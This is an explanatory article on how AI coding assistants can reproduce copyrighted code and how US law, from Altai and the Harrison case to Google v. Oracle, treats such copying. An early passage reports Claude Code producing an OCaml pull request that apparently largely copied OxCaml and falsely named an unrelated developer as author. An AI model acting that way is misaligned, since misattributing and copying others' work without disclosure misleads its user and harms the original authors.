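# Code copying by AI coding assistants and the Google v. Oracle decision on software copyright

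## How coding assistants copy code, and when copying infringes

AI coding assistants use language models to write or edit code on request. Early ones completed the line a programmer was typing, and the newest build whole programs. Companies train the models on enormous amounts of existing code, much of it under copyright, and the assistants sometimes produce code that matches someone else's program. The user usually cannot tell when this happens. Whether the user has infringed a copyright depends largely on rules that American courts made for novels, songs and hand-written software, and on *Google v. Oracle*, the 2021 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Google lawfully copied interface code from the Java programming platform.

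In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer science professor at Texas A&M University, typed a short comment into a C++ file asking for a "sparse matrix transpose". A sparse matrix is a table of numbers that are nearly all zero, and transposing it swaps its rows and columns. DevClass reported that GitHub Copilot, the assistant sold by the code-hosting company GitHub, returned a function very close to one Davis had written himself, including the comments. Davis had published his function under the LGPL, an open-source licence with conditions attached, but the suggestion came without any licence. He had also switched on Copilot's filter against suggestions that match public code. Another developer got a similar result, so the match did not depend on Davis being the one typing. Alex Graveley, the GitHub engineer who invented Copilot, replied that the two pieces of code were "similar, but different".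 That may be true, but whether the suggestion infringes depends on which similarities count under copyright law.

### Three routes

The model had most likely memorised Davis's function. Training adjusts a model's numerical weights so that it predicts the next piece of text well. If a passage occurs many times in the training data, the model can memorise it and reproduce it almost word for word when given the right opening words. Popular open-source code is especially likely to be memorised because programmers paste the same files into many projects. GitHub estimated at the time that about 1% of suggestions contained a match with the training data of more than roughly 150 characters.

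An assistant can also copy code from its input, even if the model never memorised it. Current assistants open the files in a project, search the web and download other people's code. In November 2025 the developer Joel Reymont submitted some 13,000 lines, written by Anthropic's Claude Code under his supervision, to the maintainers of the OCaml programming language. According to BestHub's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, the new files named Mark Shinwell as an author. Shinwell had nothing to do with the submission, but he contributes to OxCaml, a separate open-source project that adds the same debugging feature to OCaml. A participant in the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)* called the work largely a copy of OxCaml's and pointed out that it lacked the same features. The programmer joshua stein (2025) quoted the submitter's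 explanation: "AI decided to do so and I didn't question it." OxCaml's code is public, so Claude Code may have read it while working or reproduced it from training, and the files would look much the same either way.

The remaining way to copy is rewriting, in which a developer gives the assistant an existing program and asks for the same thing in other words or in another programming language. The result may not share a single line with the original. In November 2026, Asahi Linux, the volunteer project that brings Linux to Apple's recent Macs, complained that outsiders had taken unfinished code from its contributors and either published it without credit or had language models rewrite it to hide where it came from. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reproduced the project's statement. People already did this kind of rewriting by hand, renaming variables and moving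 functions around, but it was slow. The maintainers of chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters, by contrast, openly used Claude Code to rewrite it and then changed its licence, as OSnews' *the great license washing has begun* described.

### Source code, compiled code and licences

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copyright protects both. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, treated this as settled law in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992), the leading American case on copying between programs. It reasoned that Congress meant programs to count as literary works. Many companies distribute only the compiled version, so the source stays out of a model's training data unless somebody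 leaks it. Engineers can still rebuild readable code from a compiled program, a process called decompilation.

Code is proprietary if its owner keeps the source private or publishes it without granting any right to reuse it. Open-source licences grant that right on certain conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT allow almost any use, including sale in a closed product, as long as the copyright notice stays with the code. Copyleft licences are stricter. Under the GPL, anyone who distributes a modified version must release its source under the GPL as well. The LGPL, which Davis used, is less strict than the GPL. A program that only calls an LGPL library can keep its own terms, but changes to the library itself must stay under the LGPL.

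Open-source licence terms are not always compatible. Matthew Butterick, in *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, a lawyer and programmer's polemic against Copilot, explains that he cannot put GPL code into one of his MIT-licensed projects because he would be granting permissions he never received. A user who accepts a GPL function that the assistant has memorised can unknowingly make the same mistake. David A. Wheeler (2021), in *It's not just the GPL or protective licenses*, pointed out that practically every open-source licence requires attribution, so an assistant that drops the notice puts its user in breach of permissive licences too. Removing a notice can also lead to a separate claim under section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which protects the notices themselves. GitHub has since added a Copilot feature that shows users matching public code and its licences, according to ITPro's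 *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers*.

Asahi Linux responded to the rewriting by moving its code from MIT to the GPL. Its statement that the MIT licence "explicitly allows" what happened is only partly right. MIT does allow rewriting and commercial resale, but whoever published the project's code without attribution had already broken the licence's one real condition. The GPL adds a duty to publish source, which makes copying easier to notice. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) compares the change to Wine's move from MIT to the LGPL in 2002 over similar worries. Wine is software for running Windows programs on Linux. Asahi had chosen MIT so that the BSD operating systems could share its work, and some of the criticism came from the BSD side. The stricter licence also can't prevent a rewrite that takes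 nothing copyright protects, because the rewriter doesn't need a licence.

### What an owner must prove

An owner who sues in the United States has to prove a valid copyright, copying in fact, and substantial similarity in protected expression, the part of a work that copyright covers. Owners seldom have a witness to the copying, so they may instead show that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are alike.

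Copyright infringement requires copying, so a programmer who writes the same function without drawing on the original does not infringe, even if the two match exactly. Judge Learned Hand wrote in a 1924 music case, in a passage that GW Law reproduces, that the law does not stop people who "independently arrive at the precise combination" of notes or words that someone else has copyrighted. Patent law is stricter, since an inventor can infringe a patent without ever having heard of it.

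Someone who uses a coding assistant is less able to claim independent creation than someone who works alone, because the model may have been trained on code the user never saw. If the code is public, its owner can argue that the model had access to it through the training data. This is harder for an owner of private code, who would need to show how the code became available to others.

In *Altai*, a company was in much the same position as a firm that ships code its assistant has memorised. Claude Arney, a programmer at Computer Associates, left in January 1984 to work for a competitor, Altai. He took with him the source code of ADAPTER, a component that let Computer Associates' scheduling program run on different IBM operating systems. Altai had recruited him to help adapt its own scheduling program, ZEKE, to another IBM operating system. Arney persuaded Altai to add a component like ADAPTER,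 without saying where he had got the idea, and about 30% of the code in the result, OSCAR 3.4, came from ADAPTER. No one else at Altai knew of the copying until Computer Associates sued in 1988, but the trial judge still awarded $364,444 for OSCAR 3.4, and Altai gave up its appeal on that point. The analogy is imperfect, because employers are responsible for their employees' work and an assistant is a product, not an employee. But Altai itself also reproduced and sold the program, and a firm that sells its assistant's output does the same.

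### Copying without knowing it

A person can infringe copyright without knowing it. The law professor R. Anthony Reese writes in *Innocent Infringement in U.S. Copyright Law* that since 1931 a defendant's state of mind has not affected liability for direct infringement. Courts have even accepted that a person can copy subconsciously.

The best-known example is the Southern District of New York's *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976). The owner of "He's So Fine", a hit for the Chiffons in 1963, sued George Harrison over "My Sweet Lord". The older song repeats one short phrase four times and then another four times. Harrison's repeats the first phrase four times and the second three times, with the same harmonies and the same grace note in the same place. Neither phrase was original, but the experts agreed that the pattern was highly unusual. Judge Richard Owen did not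 believe that Harrison had copied on purpose. He concluded that Harrison's subconscious had supplied a tune that "already had worked in a song his conscious mind did not remember", and held that this was infringement.

On appeal, in *ABKCO Music Inc. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1983), Harrison's side argued that six years had passed between his hearing one song and writing the other, and that liability for subconscious copying would make copyright too much like patent law. The Second Circuit rejected both arguments. The judges reasoned that independent creation remained lawful, and that a defence of innocent intent would be so hard to disprove that it could severely weaken the protection Congress had intended. They left innocence some role in the choice of remedy, but this helped Harrison little. In 1981 Judge Owen had put the damages at $1,599,987, and he limited what Harrison had to pay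 to $587,000 plus interest only because a company run by Harrison's former business manager had bought the claim against him, in breach of its duty to him.

A model's weights are only loosely comparable to Harrison's subconscious. Harrison had heard the song, whereas the typical Copilot user has never seen the function, and a different party trained the model. For the user, Altai's liability for what Arney did is probably the nearer precedent. The Harrison litigation is more useful for showing what kind of match will persuade a court. In it, the Second Circuit distinguished a 1940 case that the defendant had won because "simple, trite themes" tend to recur on their own and the older song was hardly known. Much everyday code is also simple enough to recur without copying.

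### Idea and expression

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 case about a book that taught a bookkeeping method and included ruled forms for using it. The Supreme Court held that a rival could publish much the same forms because nobody could use the method without them. When there is essentially only one way to express an idea, lawyers say that the idea and expression have merged, and anyone may copy the expression too.

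Programs are hard to divide like this because nearly everything in them does something. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), another appeals court, the Third Circuit, treated a program's overall purpose, running a dental laboratory efficiently, as its idea, and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. On that view, almost the entire structure of a program would belong to whoever writes it first. The Second Circuit refused to follow this approach in *Altai* because a program consists of many smaller routines, each with its own idea.

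They proposed a test in three steps, now known as abstraction, filtration and comparison. It is easiest to follow on something small. Suppose a programmer has written this Python function and claims that an assistant copied it:

```python
def sort_scores(scores):
    # pick up one card at a time, like a bridge hand
    for i in range(1, len(scores)):
        card = scores[i]
        gap = i
        while gap > 0 and scores[gap - 1] > card:
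            scores[gap] = scores[gap - 1]
            gap = gap - 1
        scores[gap] = card
    return scores
```

Abstraction means describing the owner's program at several levels, from the literal text up to its general purpose. Filtration means removing from each level whatever copyright does not protect. The court must remove ideas, anything in the public domain, and anything dictated by efficiency or by outside factors such as the hardware, compatibility with other programs or accepted programming practice. As an example of unprotected code, the programmer Philip Greenspun gives a call to a standard library that is the only way to put text on an Android phone's screen.

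| Level | In this function | Does it survive filtration? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | put a list in ascending order | No, this is an idea |
| Method | insertion sort | No, this is a process, and textbooks have taught it for decades |
| Inputs and outputs | one list in, the same list out | No, the task dictates them |
| Steps | hold one item, shift larger ones to the right, put it in the gap | No, there are very few efficient ways to carry out the method |
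| Text | the wording of the ten lines | Only the comment and perhaps the names `card` and `gap` |

In the last step, comparison, the court asks whether the defendant took any of what is left, and how much that portion matters to the owner's program as a whole. If the assistant produced an insertion sort with different names and no comment, it took nothing protected. If it produced the bridge-hand comment word for word, the comment would be strong evidence of copying, as the grace note was in Harrison's song. But the protected material would amount to only one comment and two variable names, so the owner would very probably lose, especially if the function were a tiny part of a large program. In *Altai*, a few items resembled protected elements of ADAPTER, but the court thought them too minor to matter.

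Davis would have a better case than the owner of the sorting function, because his code involved more choices and the comments matched too. A court would still filter out the standard technique for transposing a sparse matrix, and GitHub could point to the differences that Graveley mentioned. But small changes to copied code do not prevent infringement. Learned Hand explained in 1930 that if protection stopped at the literal text, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". Larger programs contain more decisions that neither efficiency nor compatibility forced on the author, so more should remain protected after filtering, but how much more is hard to predict. The Second Circuit conceded that the limits of protection for program structure were "not completely clear", and Digital Law Online, a treatise by a computer scientist, criticizes the test for using language unfamiliar to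 the experts who have to apply it.

The court used the test to decide the other half of *Altai*. After it was sued, Altai locked away Arney's copy of ADAPTER and excluded him from the rewrite. Eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR 3.4 spent about six months rewriting the copied sections from a description of the operating system services the program needed. Altai won on the new version, OSCAR 3.5. Virtually no identical lines remained, and both programs requested the same services because of the operating system itself.

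Programmers call this procedure a clean-room rewrite. An assistant with the original source in its input does not follow it, but that alone may not decide a case. The court assumed for the sake of argument that Altai had access to ADAPTER when it made OSCAR 3.5, and Altai still won, because almost everything the two programs had in common was unprotected. So a rewrite made with access to the source could be lawful if it kept only ideas and functional necessities. However, the copyright owner also has the exclusive right to authorise derivative works, meaning works based on an earlier one, such as translations. A routine-by-routine translation into another programming language can keep much of the original's structure, which this test examines.

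Code that doesn't infringe copyright can still violate trade secret law, which can protect the ideas that section 102(b) excludes from copyright. The Second Circuit sent the trade secret claim back to the trial court because OSCAR 3.5 might still contain secrets that Arney brought with him.

A defendant who loses on similarity can still plead fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work; the amount and importance of the portion used relative to the whole; and the effect of the use on the original's market or value. Google finally won against Oracle on this defence, although its engineers had deliberately copied lines of Java word for word.

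## Oracle v. Google: the Java interface and the nine copied lines

Sun Microsystems released Java in 1996. Java is both a programming language and a platform, a body of ready-made software that lets one program run on many kinds of computer. In 2005 Google bought a start-up called Android to build a platform for smartphones, and it wanted the millions of people who already wrote Java to be able to write programs for it. Google and Sun spent months negotiating a licence. Sun wanted programs written for one Java system to run on all the others. Google would not promise that for Android, and the talks failed. About a hundred Google engineers spent more than three years building the platform, and the first Android phones went on sale in 2008. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and sued Google the same year.

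### Declaring code and implementing code

Much of the Java platform consists of small programs that do common jobs, such as finding a cosine or printing text on a screen. Sun called each of them a method. It grouped methods into classes and classes into packages. Programmers reach them through an application programming interface, or API, a set of named commands. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2012), Judge William Alsup compared the Java API to a library in which each package is a shelf, each class a book, and each method a chapter on how to do something. His example was a method that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

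```java
package java.lang;

public class Math {
    public static int max(int x, int y) {   // declaring code
        if (x > y) return x;                // implementing code
        else return y;                      // implementing code
    }
}
```

The line that begins `public static` names the method, `max`, and specifies that it takes two whole numbers (`int` is short for integer) and returns one. The word `public` lets other programs use the method, and `static` lets them use it without first creating an object of the class. The two lines below it are the implementing code, which compares the numbers. A programmer who types `java.lang.Math.max(2, 3)` gets 3 back without having to look at that code.

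Google kept the declarations and wrote its own implementing code. For `max`, a new body could be as simple as `return x > y ? x : y;`, which gives the same answers in different words. But if Google had changed the declaration by renaming the method `larger`, any existing Java code that called `Math.max` would have failed on Android, and programmers would have had to learn the new name.

Google did this for 37 of Java's 166 packages, the ones it thought most useful on a phone. Java's versions of these packages had 677 classes and interfaces (an interface here is a close relative of a class) and 6,508 methods. Android's versions had 616 and 6,088. Only 3% of the lines in the 37 packages were the same. The Federal Circuit's *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2014) gives the number of copied lines as 7,000, while the US Supreme Court's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc* (2021) gives it as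 about 11,500, or 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in the whole API. Since a declaration also fixes a method's place in a class and a package, Google copied Sun's arrangement of the methods along with the lines. The lawyers called this arrangement the "structure, sequence, and organization".

Oracle offered the packages on three sets of terms. The GPL cost nothing but required users to share their own changes. A commercial licence let companies keep their code secret in return for royalties. The Specification License let a company use the declarations and organisation if it wrote its own implementing code and passed Sun's compatibility tests. Google did roughly this, but without the licence or the tests.

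### Judge Alsup's ruling and Lotus v. Borland

Google admitted copying the declarations, so the main dispute was whether copyright protected them. The parties agreed that Alsup would decide this and a jury would decide infringement and fair use. Alsup told the jurors to assume that copyright covered the organisation of the packages, so that if he ruled against protection and an appeals court disagreed, it could reinstate their verdict without another trial. On 7 May 2012 the jury found that Google had infringed the copyright in the 37 packages, but it could not agree on fair use. On 31 May Alsup ruled that copyright did not protect what Google had copied from the packages, and he dismissed that claim.

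Alsup first considered the individual declarations. In Java, two methods that have the same name and do the same job must have the same declaration, except for the names of their inputs. Alsup regarded a method's specification as the idea and the code that implements it as the expression. Because there was only one way to write the specification, he concluded that idea and expression had merged. Google could have built a working system with other names, but Alsup held that copyright never covers names or short phrases.

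Alsup found the organisation harder to decide. Java does not require the cosine method to sit in the same class as `max`, and he accepted that Sun's arrangement was creative and original. But the arrangement was also a hierarchy of more than six thousand commands, each of which sets off a particular function, so he classed it as a "system or method of operation", which section 102(b) excludes from copyright.

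The closest precedent for this was *Lotus v. Borland*, a 1995 decision of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. The Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet program had 469 commands, such as Copy and Print, arranged in more than 50 menus. Users could store a series of commands as a macro and run it with a single keystroke. Borland copied the entire menu hierarchy, but none of Lotus's code, into a competing spreadsheet so that Lotus users could switch without learning new commands or rewriting their macros. The trial court ruled for Lotus because there are many ways to arrange a spreadsheet's menus. The First Circuit reversed. It defined a method of operation as whatever people use to run or control a thing, "whether it be a car, a food processor, or a computer", and held that it did not matter whether Lotus could have designed the menus differently. The Supreme Court took the case and split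 four to four, which left the First Circuit's ruling in place but set no national precedent.

Java programmers were in much the same position as Lotus users with macros. Before Android existed, they had written and owned millions of lines of code that called Java's methods by name. Alsup reasoned that some of this code could run on Android only if Google kept the same names and groupings. He also objected to the breadth of Oracle's claim. The Patent Office examines an invention before granting a twenty-year patent, but Oracle's copyright would last 95 years with no comparable examination. It would also cover every way of carrying out the same commands, although Sun had written only one. Alsup limited his ruling to the facts of the case and denied that he was making the Java packages free for everyone.

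### The Federal Circuit's reversal

Oracle appealed to the Federal Circuit, the court in Washington that hears patent appeals. The case went there instead of to the Ninth Circuit, the regional appeals court for California, because Oracle's original lawsuit had included patent claims, even though the jury rejected them and Oracle did not appeal that part. On copyright questions the Federal Circuit had to apply Ninth Circuit law. In May 2014 it reversed Alsup's ruling on the 37 packages.

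The two courts disagreed about merger because they defined the idea differently. If the idea is a method that existing programs can call as `java.lang.Math.max`, there is only one way to declare it. If it is a method that returns the larger of two numbers, Sun could also have called it `Math.maximum` or `Arith.larger`, as Oracle pointed out. The Federal Circuit chose the broader description because it thought a court should consider the choices open to the author at the time of writing, not those open to a later copier. For the same reason, it rejected Google's argument that the Java packages had become an industry standard. It found no authority for the claim that a work loses its copyright by becoming popular.

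The judges left room for an exception. Programmers can do very little in Java without three core packages, `java.lang`, `java.io` and `java.util`. If Sun had few ways of writing these, merger might excuse copying them. Google had not separated the core packages from the other 34 in its argument, so the judges did not decide the point.

The Federal Circuit judges observed that the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* is also a string of short phrases. Oracle was claiming 7,000 lines that Sun had selected and arranged, not any single name. This convincingly answers Alsup's point about short phrases. It suggests that a developer has little to fear from the ruling if an assistant reproduces a single declaration, but more if it reproduces the declarations of an entire library.

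The Federal Circuit also refused to follow *Lotus*. The judges argued that every program carries out some function, so if function alone ruled out protection, no program would be protected, and Congress clearly meant programs to have some protection. The Ninth Circuit had already accepted that a program's structure can be protected expression, and it had endorsed the three-step test from *Altai*, under which a functional program can still contain protected expression. The Java interface could have been organized in many ways. To set a time zone, a Java programmer calls `setTimeZone` in a class named `DateFormat`, whereas Apple gives time zones their own class, `NSTimeZone`, and Microsoft uses yet another structure.

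One of the Federal Circuit's reasons for setting *Lotus* aside is weak. It wrote that the First Circuit had found Lotus's commands uncreative, but by its own summary of the case, the First Circuit had accepted that Lotus's developers made some expressive choices. The First Circuit thought those choices were irrelevant. The two courts disagree about the law, and the differences between spreadsheets and Java do not explain the disagreement.

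The Federal Circuit held that Google's desire for interoperability, the ability of one program to work with another, had no bearing on whether copyright protected Sun's work. Only compatibility requirements that had constrained Sun could count at that stage, though Google could raise its own reasons later as part of fair use. The judges also doubted that Android was compatible with Java in any useful sense. Google's lawyer told them that a Java program that used only the 37 packages would run on Android, but he could not name such a program. The judges concluded that Google had really wanted programmers who already knew the Java commands.

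Under the opinion, when a defendant admits copying a distinct portion of code word for word, a court can skip most of the *Altai* test and ask only whether copyright protects that portion. This would simplify a case over code that an assistant had memorised. Oracle also argued that Google had paraphrased the rest of the structure by writing new implementing code under the old declarations. A company that has an assistant translate a program while keeping its names and the layout of its functions could face the same argument. The judges quoted Ralph Oman, a former head of the US Copyright Office, as saying that Oracle would have had no copyright claim if Google had studied the packages to learn what they did and then written its own structure and code.

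The court reinstated the jury's verdict of infringement and sent the question of fair use back for a new trial.

### Which rulings still bind

Google (2014) asked the Supreme Court whether copyright covers a system or method of operation that its author could have written in more than one way. The Court declined to hear the case in 2015. A second jury then found fair use, the Federal Circuit overturned the verdict in 2018, and Google petitioned again. The justices agreed to consider both protectability and fair use. In April 2021 the Court assumed "purely for argument's sake" that copyright could cover the entire Java API, and ruled for Google on fair use by six votes to two. The majority explained that because technology and business were changing quickly, it should decide no more than the dispute required.

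The Supreme Court's ruling on fair use binds every American court, but it did not answer the question that had divided Alsup and the Federal Circuit. Alsup's order has no force because the Federal Circuit reversed it. The Federal Circuit's 2014 opinion interprets Ninth Circuit law, and the Ninth Circuit is free to disagree with it. Trial judges in California need not follow it either in an ordinary copyright case, which would go to the Ninth Circuit on appeal. If the plaintiff also sues over a patent, however, the appeal will normally go to the Federal Circuit, where the 2014 opinion would be the natural starting point. An API owner that also has a patent claim therefore has some influence over which court hears its appeal.

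*Lotus* still binds the federal trial courts in Massachusetts and the rest of the First Circuit. Even the Federal Circuit relied on it in *Hutchins v. Zoll Medical* (2007), an appeal from Massachusetts over software that guides rescuers through CPR, when it held that copyright did not protect the method of giving the instructions.

The Federal Circuit returned to the subject in 2023 in *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, which, like Oracle's case, came to that court because the suit included patent claims. World Programming, a British company, sells software that runs programs written for SAS's statistics package. In this suit SAS claimed copyright in the formats in which users enter instructions and the design of the reports SAS's software produces, stressing the many creative choices behind them. It did not allege that World Programming had copied its source code. The trial judge in Texas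 held a special hearing to decide which of the claimed elements copyright protected. World Programming pointed to material that was in the public domain, factual, or as conventional as an ordinary table or graph. SAS did not separate this material from the rest, and the judge dismissed its claim. The Federal Circuit, applying Fifth Circuit law, upheld the dismissal by two votes to one.

The result is compatible with the 2014 opinion, but it makes that opinion less useful to software owners. Oracle had an easier task than SAS because Google conceded that the Java API was original and that it had copied the declarations word for word. An owner who complains only of similar structure or behaviour may have to show, element by element, what survives filtration. Courts also disagree about who bears this burden. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for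 Florida, Georgia and Alabama, required the defendant to prove that the copied elements were unprotected.

SAS did much better with claims based on its licence agreement. World Programming had studied a licensed copy of the SAS software, and a jury in North Carolina found that it had broken the licence terms and committed fraud. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit upheld a judgment of about $79 million. A company can therefore owe large damages for how it obtained and used a program, even if it copied nothing that copyright protects.

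### rangeCheck and the eight decompiled files

Oracle searched all fifteen million lines of Android, as well as Google's test files. Apart from the declarations and the calls that use them, it found only two small items that Google had copied. The copying of these items is the part of the case most similar to an AI assistant inserting someone else's function into a program.

One was `rangeCheck`, a nine-line function that checks the range of a list of values before the computer sorts it. Joshua Bloch wrote it at Sun, where he worked from 1996 to 2004 before moving to Google. Around 2007, in his spare time, he wrote two sorting files that used a method called Timsort, and he put `rangeCheck` in both. He intended them for OpenJDK, an open version of Java that Sun controlled, and Sun included his Timsort file in Java. In 2009 Bloch spent about a year on the Android team and contributed the files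 to Android, with the nine lines inside. Google later removed them. Alsup called the episode "innocent and inconsequential".

Google copied the other item, eight files, more deliberately. Someone decompiled these compiled Java files of Sun's, which handled security functions for access to network files, and Google used the resulting source code to test Android. Alsup found that the files were never part of Android or installed on any phone. The Federal Circuit wrote in places that Google had copied them "into Android", but its own account of the facts agrees with Alsup's.

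Google admitted that both items came from Java. Its only defence was that they were *de minimis*, meaning too small to count as infringement. The jury rejected this for `rangeCheck` and accepted it for the eight files. Alsup let the verdict on `rangeCheck` stand despite his low opinion of the claim. He overturned the verdict on the files because Google had copied them whole and a witness had testified, without contradiction, that their use was significant.

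On appeal, Google argued that nine lines were a tiny fraction of the 2.8 million in the 166 Java packages. The Federal Circuit replied that there is no minimum number of lines below which copying is lawful, and considered how much the copied code mattered. Oracle's expert, John Mitchell, had testified that an Android device calls `rangeCheck` 2,600 times while starting up, and that using the eight files for tests was a significant use even if they were never part of the product. Google offered no testimony to rebut this, so the judges upheld liability for both `rangeCheck` and the eight files. They did not decide whether *de minimis* copying is a separate defence in the Ninth Circuit, where some decisions recognise it and another suggests that the small amount copied should be considered under fair use.

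The ruling on `rangeCheck` is weaker support for owners of short functions than it first appears. How often a computer runs a function shows that the function is useful, but it is very little evidence of how much of the author's expression the nine lines contain. Any other range check in the same place would run just as often. A defendant could argue that such a simple check has few sensible versions and should not survive filtration, much like the sorting function in the previous section. Google did not make that argument about `rangeCheck`, and the judges did not consider it. A defendant with its own expert might also persuade a jury that such a function is trivial.

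The ruling on the eight files may matter more to companies that use coding assistants. Copyright gives the owner control over reproduction as well as sale, so a company can infringe by copying code into tests that it never ships. Google was also liable for `rangeCheck` despite Bloch's good faith, which fits the rule that a defendant can infringe without meaning to.

The parties agreed on damages of zero dollars for both items, and Alsup entered judgment for Oracle in that amount. Because the figure came from an agreement, it does not show what a court would award for nine copied lines.

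## Google v. Oracle at the Supreme Court: why the copying was fair use

The first trial had left open whether Google's copying of the Java declarations was fair use, and a second jury decided that question in San Francisco in May 2016. The ten jurors had to treat infringement as settled, and Google had to show that fair use was more likely than not. They sided with Google after deliberating for about three days, according to King's *Google Prevails in Copyright Fight Against Oracle* (2016). The verdict defeated Oracle's $9 billion claim (Insurance Journal, *Jury Sides with Google; Oracle Loses $9 Billion Copyright Claim*, 2016).

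### The 2016 verdict and the 2018 reversal

Judge Alsup had limited the trial to two older versions of Java and to Android on phones and tablets. The jurors heard nothing about Android in cars, televisions or watches, which Oracle could still sue over separately. The two sides agreed that writing in the Java language requires 62 particular classes, spread across three packages, and that the necessary code came to 170 lines. Oracle conceded that copying those lines was fair.

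Alsup thought the concession helped Google because nothing in the Java library marks which classes are necessary, so a programmer could easily regard the rest as equally free to use. He let the verdict stand, partly because Sun had already released the same packages at no cost in OpenJDK, under the GPL. The jury could conclude that Android did no more damage to the market for Java than Sun had expected from that release.

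Oracle appealed, and the Federal Circuit overturned the verdict in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2018). The court assumed that the jury had resolved the disputed facts in Google's favour wherever the evidence allowed, but held that judges decide whether those facts amount to fair use.

By then Google had conceded that the declarations did the same job in Android as in Java. The judges therefore held that the use was not transformative, meaning that it did not give the material a new purpose or character. They wrote that copying the declarations to teach people how to design an API could have qualified, but moving them unchanged from one platform to another did not. They also found that smartphones were not a new setting, because Oracle had licensed Java to phone makers such as Danger and Nokia before Android existed.

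On the amount taken, the judges pointed out that Google had copied 11,330 more lines than the language required. As evidence of market harm, they cited Amazon, which had paid to use Java in its Kindle and then chose Android for the Kindle Fire. They saw "nothing fair" in copying Oracle's work word for word to do the same job in a rival product, and ordered a trial on damages. Google asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

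The judges who ruled on the case scored the four factors very differently:

| Factor | Federal Circuit, 2018 | Supreme Court majority, 2021 | Dissent, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Against fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the copyrighted work | For, with little weight | For | Possibly for |
| Amount taken | Neutral at best | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | Heavily against | For | Against |

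### The majority's four factors

Justice Stephen Breyer wrote the US Supreme Court's majority opinion for himself and five others. Justice Amy Coney Barrett took no part. Google had argued that a jury's verdict on fair use should be close to final, but Breyer agreed with the Federal Circuit that whether the facts amount to fair use is a question of law. He still took the facts as the jury could have found them, and much of his opinion rests on testimony from the 2016 trial, so a later defendant with weaker witnesses could lose under the same rules.

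Breyer began with the statute's second factor, the nature of the copied work. He called the Java API a user interface for programmers and compared its declaring code to a car's gas pedal. That code is tied to things copyright does not protect, such as the division of computing into tasks and the idea of grouping those tasks. Oracle did not object to programmers typing the commands that call the tasks. Copyright does cover the implementing code, but Google had written its own.

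Breyer then distinguished the creativity of writing implementing code from that of writing declarations. One witness had described writing implementing code for a battery-powered device as "magic", and others spoke of balancing speed against memory. The people who wrote Java's declarations had looked for names that programmers would remember easily, because Sun wanted programmers to learn the system and stay with it. Much of the declarations' value therefore came from the time programmers had spent learning them. Breyer concluded that declaring code, "if copyrightable at all", is further from the core of copyright than most programs, such as implementing code.

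In considering the purpose of the use, Breyer conceded that Google had copied the declarations partly for the reason Sun wrote them, to let programmers call up tasks. But almost anyone who copies a program, even for teaching or research, uses it to do what it already did. If that settled the matter, fair use would hardly ever apply to software. Breyer therefore considered Google's more specific purpose, which was to build a platform for a different kind of computer. Google had copied the declarations for tasks useful on a phone and had written new code to carry them out.

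Some of Google's supporters called this reimplementation, which means building a new system that responds to the words and syntax of an old one. The jury had heard that the practice was common in the industry and that Sun had reused older interfaces when it made Java. Sun's executives had expected to gain from the spread of Java to smartphones. Breyer gave little weight to Google's profits because news reporting, a standard example of fair use, is often done for money. He also doubted that a copier's bad faith is relevant to fair use.

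Whether Google copied a lot depends on what the copied code is compared with. The 11,500 lines were virtually all the declaring code for hundreds of tasks, but only 0.4% of the API's 2.86 million lines. Breyer used a one-sentence short story by Augusto Monterroso as an illustration. Copying one sentence of a novel probably takes very little of it, but copying Monterroso's sentence takes the whole story.

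He chose the larger total because the declarations exist to call up the other lines, and because Google wanted them for their familiarity to programmers, not their creativity. He also rejected the Federal Circuit's figure of 170 necessary lines, since those lines would have let programmers write in the Java language but not use what they had learned about the library, as Google wanted. He wrote that the amount copied will generally favour fair use when it is "tethered to a valid, and transformative, purpose". This makes the third factor depend heavily on the first, so a defendant whose purpose is found not to favour fair use will struggle to justify the amount copied.

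To assess the effect on the market, Breyer considered how much Oracle had lost, where the loss came from, and what the public gained. Java's main market was laptops and desktops, and Sun's attempts to enter the phone business had gone badly. Sun's former chief executive had said that Android was not the reason Sun never built a smartphone. Google's economist had testified that Android, a complete system for running a phone, did not replace Java. The failed licence talks did not persuade Breyer that Oracle had lost a market, because they had covered far more than the 37 packages and because the owner in every fair use case can claim to have lost the fee for the disputed use.

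Android had made a vast amount of money, and a win for Oracle could have given it a large share. In weighing this, Breyer drew on a concurring opinion in *Lotus v. Borland*. People may first choose an interface for its quality, but later they keep it because they are used to it. In his view, copyright does not exist to reward an owner for what other people invested in learning. He warned that if Oracle could enforce its rights, the declarations would become a lock on future programs and Oracle alone would have the key.

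In an order of 14 May 2021 in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google LLC*, the Federal Circuit withdrew its 2018 judgment on fair use, but not its view that copyright protects the declarations.

### Justice Thomas's dissent

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that Justice Breyer's majority opinion should have first decided whether copyright protects declaring code. Congress defined a computer program as instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly" to bring about a result. Thomas reasoned that implementing code does this directly and declaring code does it indirectly, by triggering implementing code, so Congress had chosen to protect both. He concluded that a court that settled this first could not then treat declaring code as less worthy of protection when it weighed fair use. In his view, the majority assumed that the code was protected and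 then used the second fair use factor to take that protection away.

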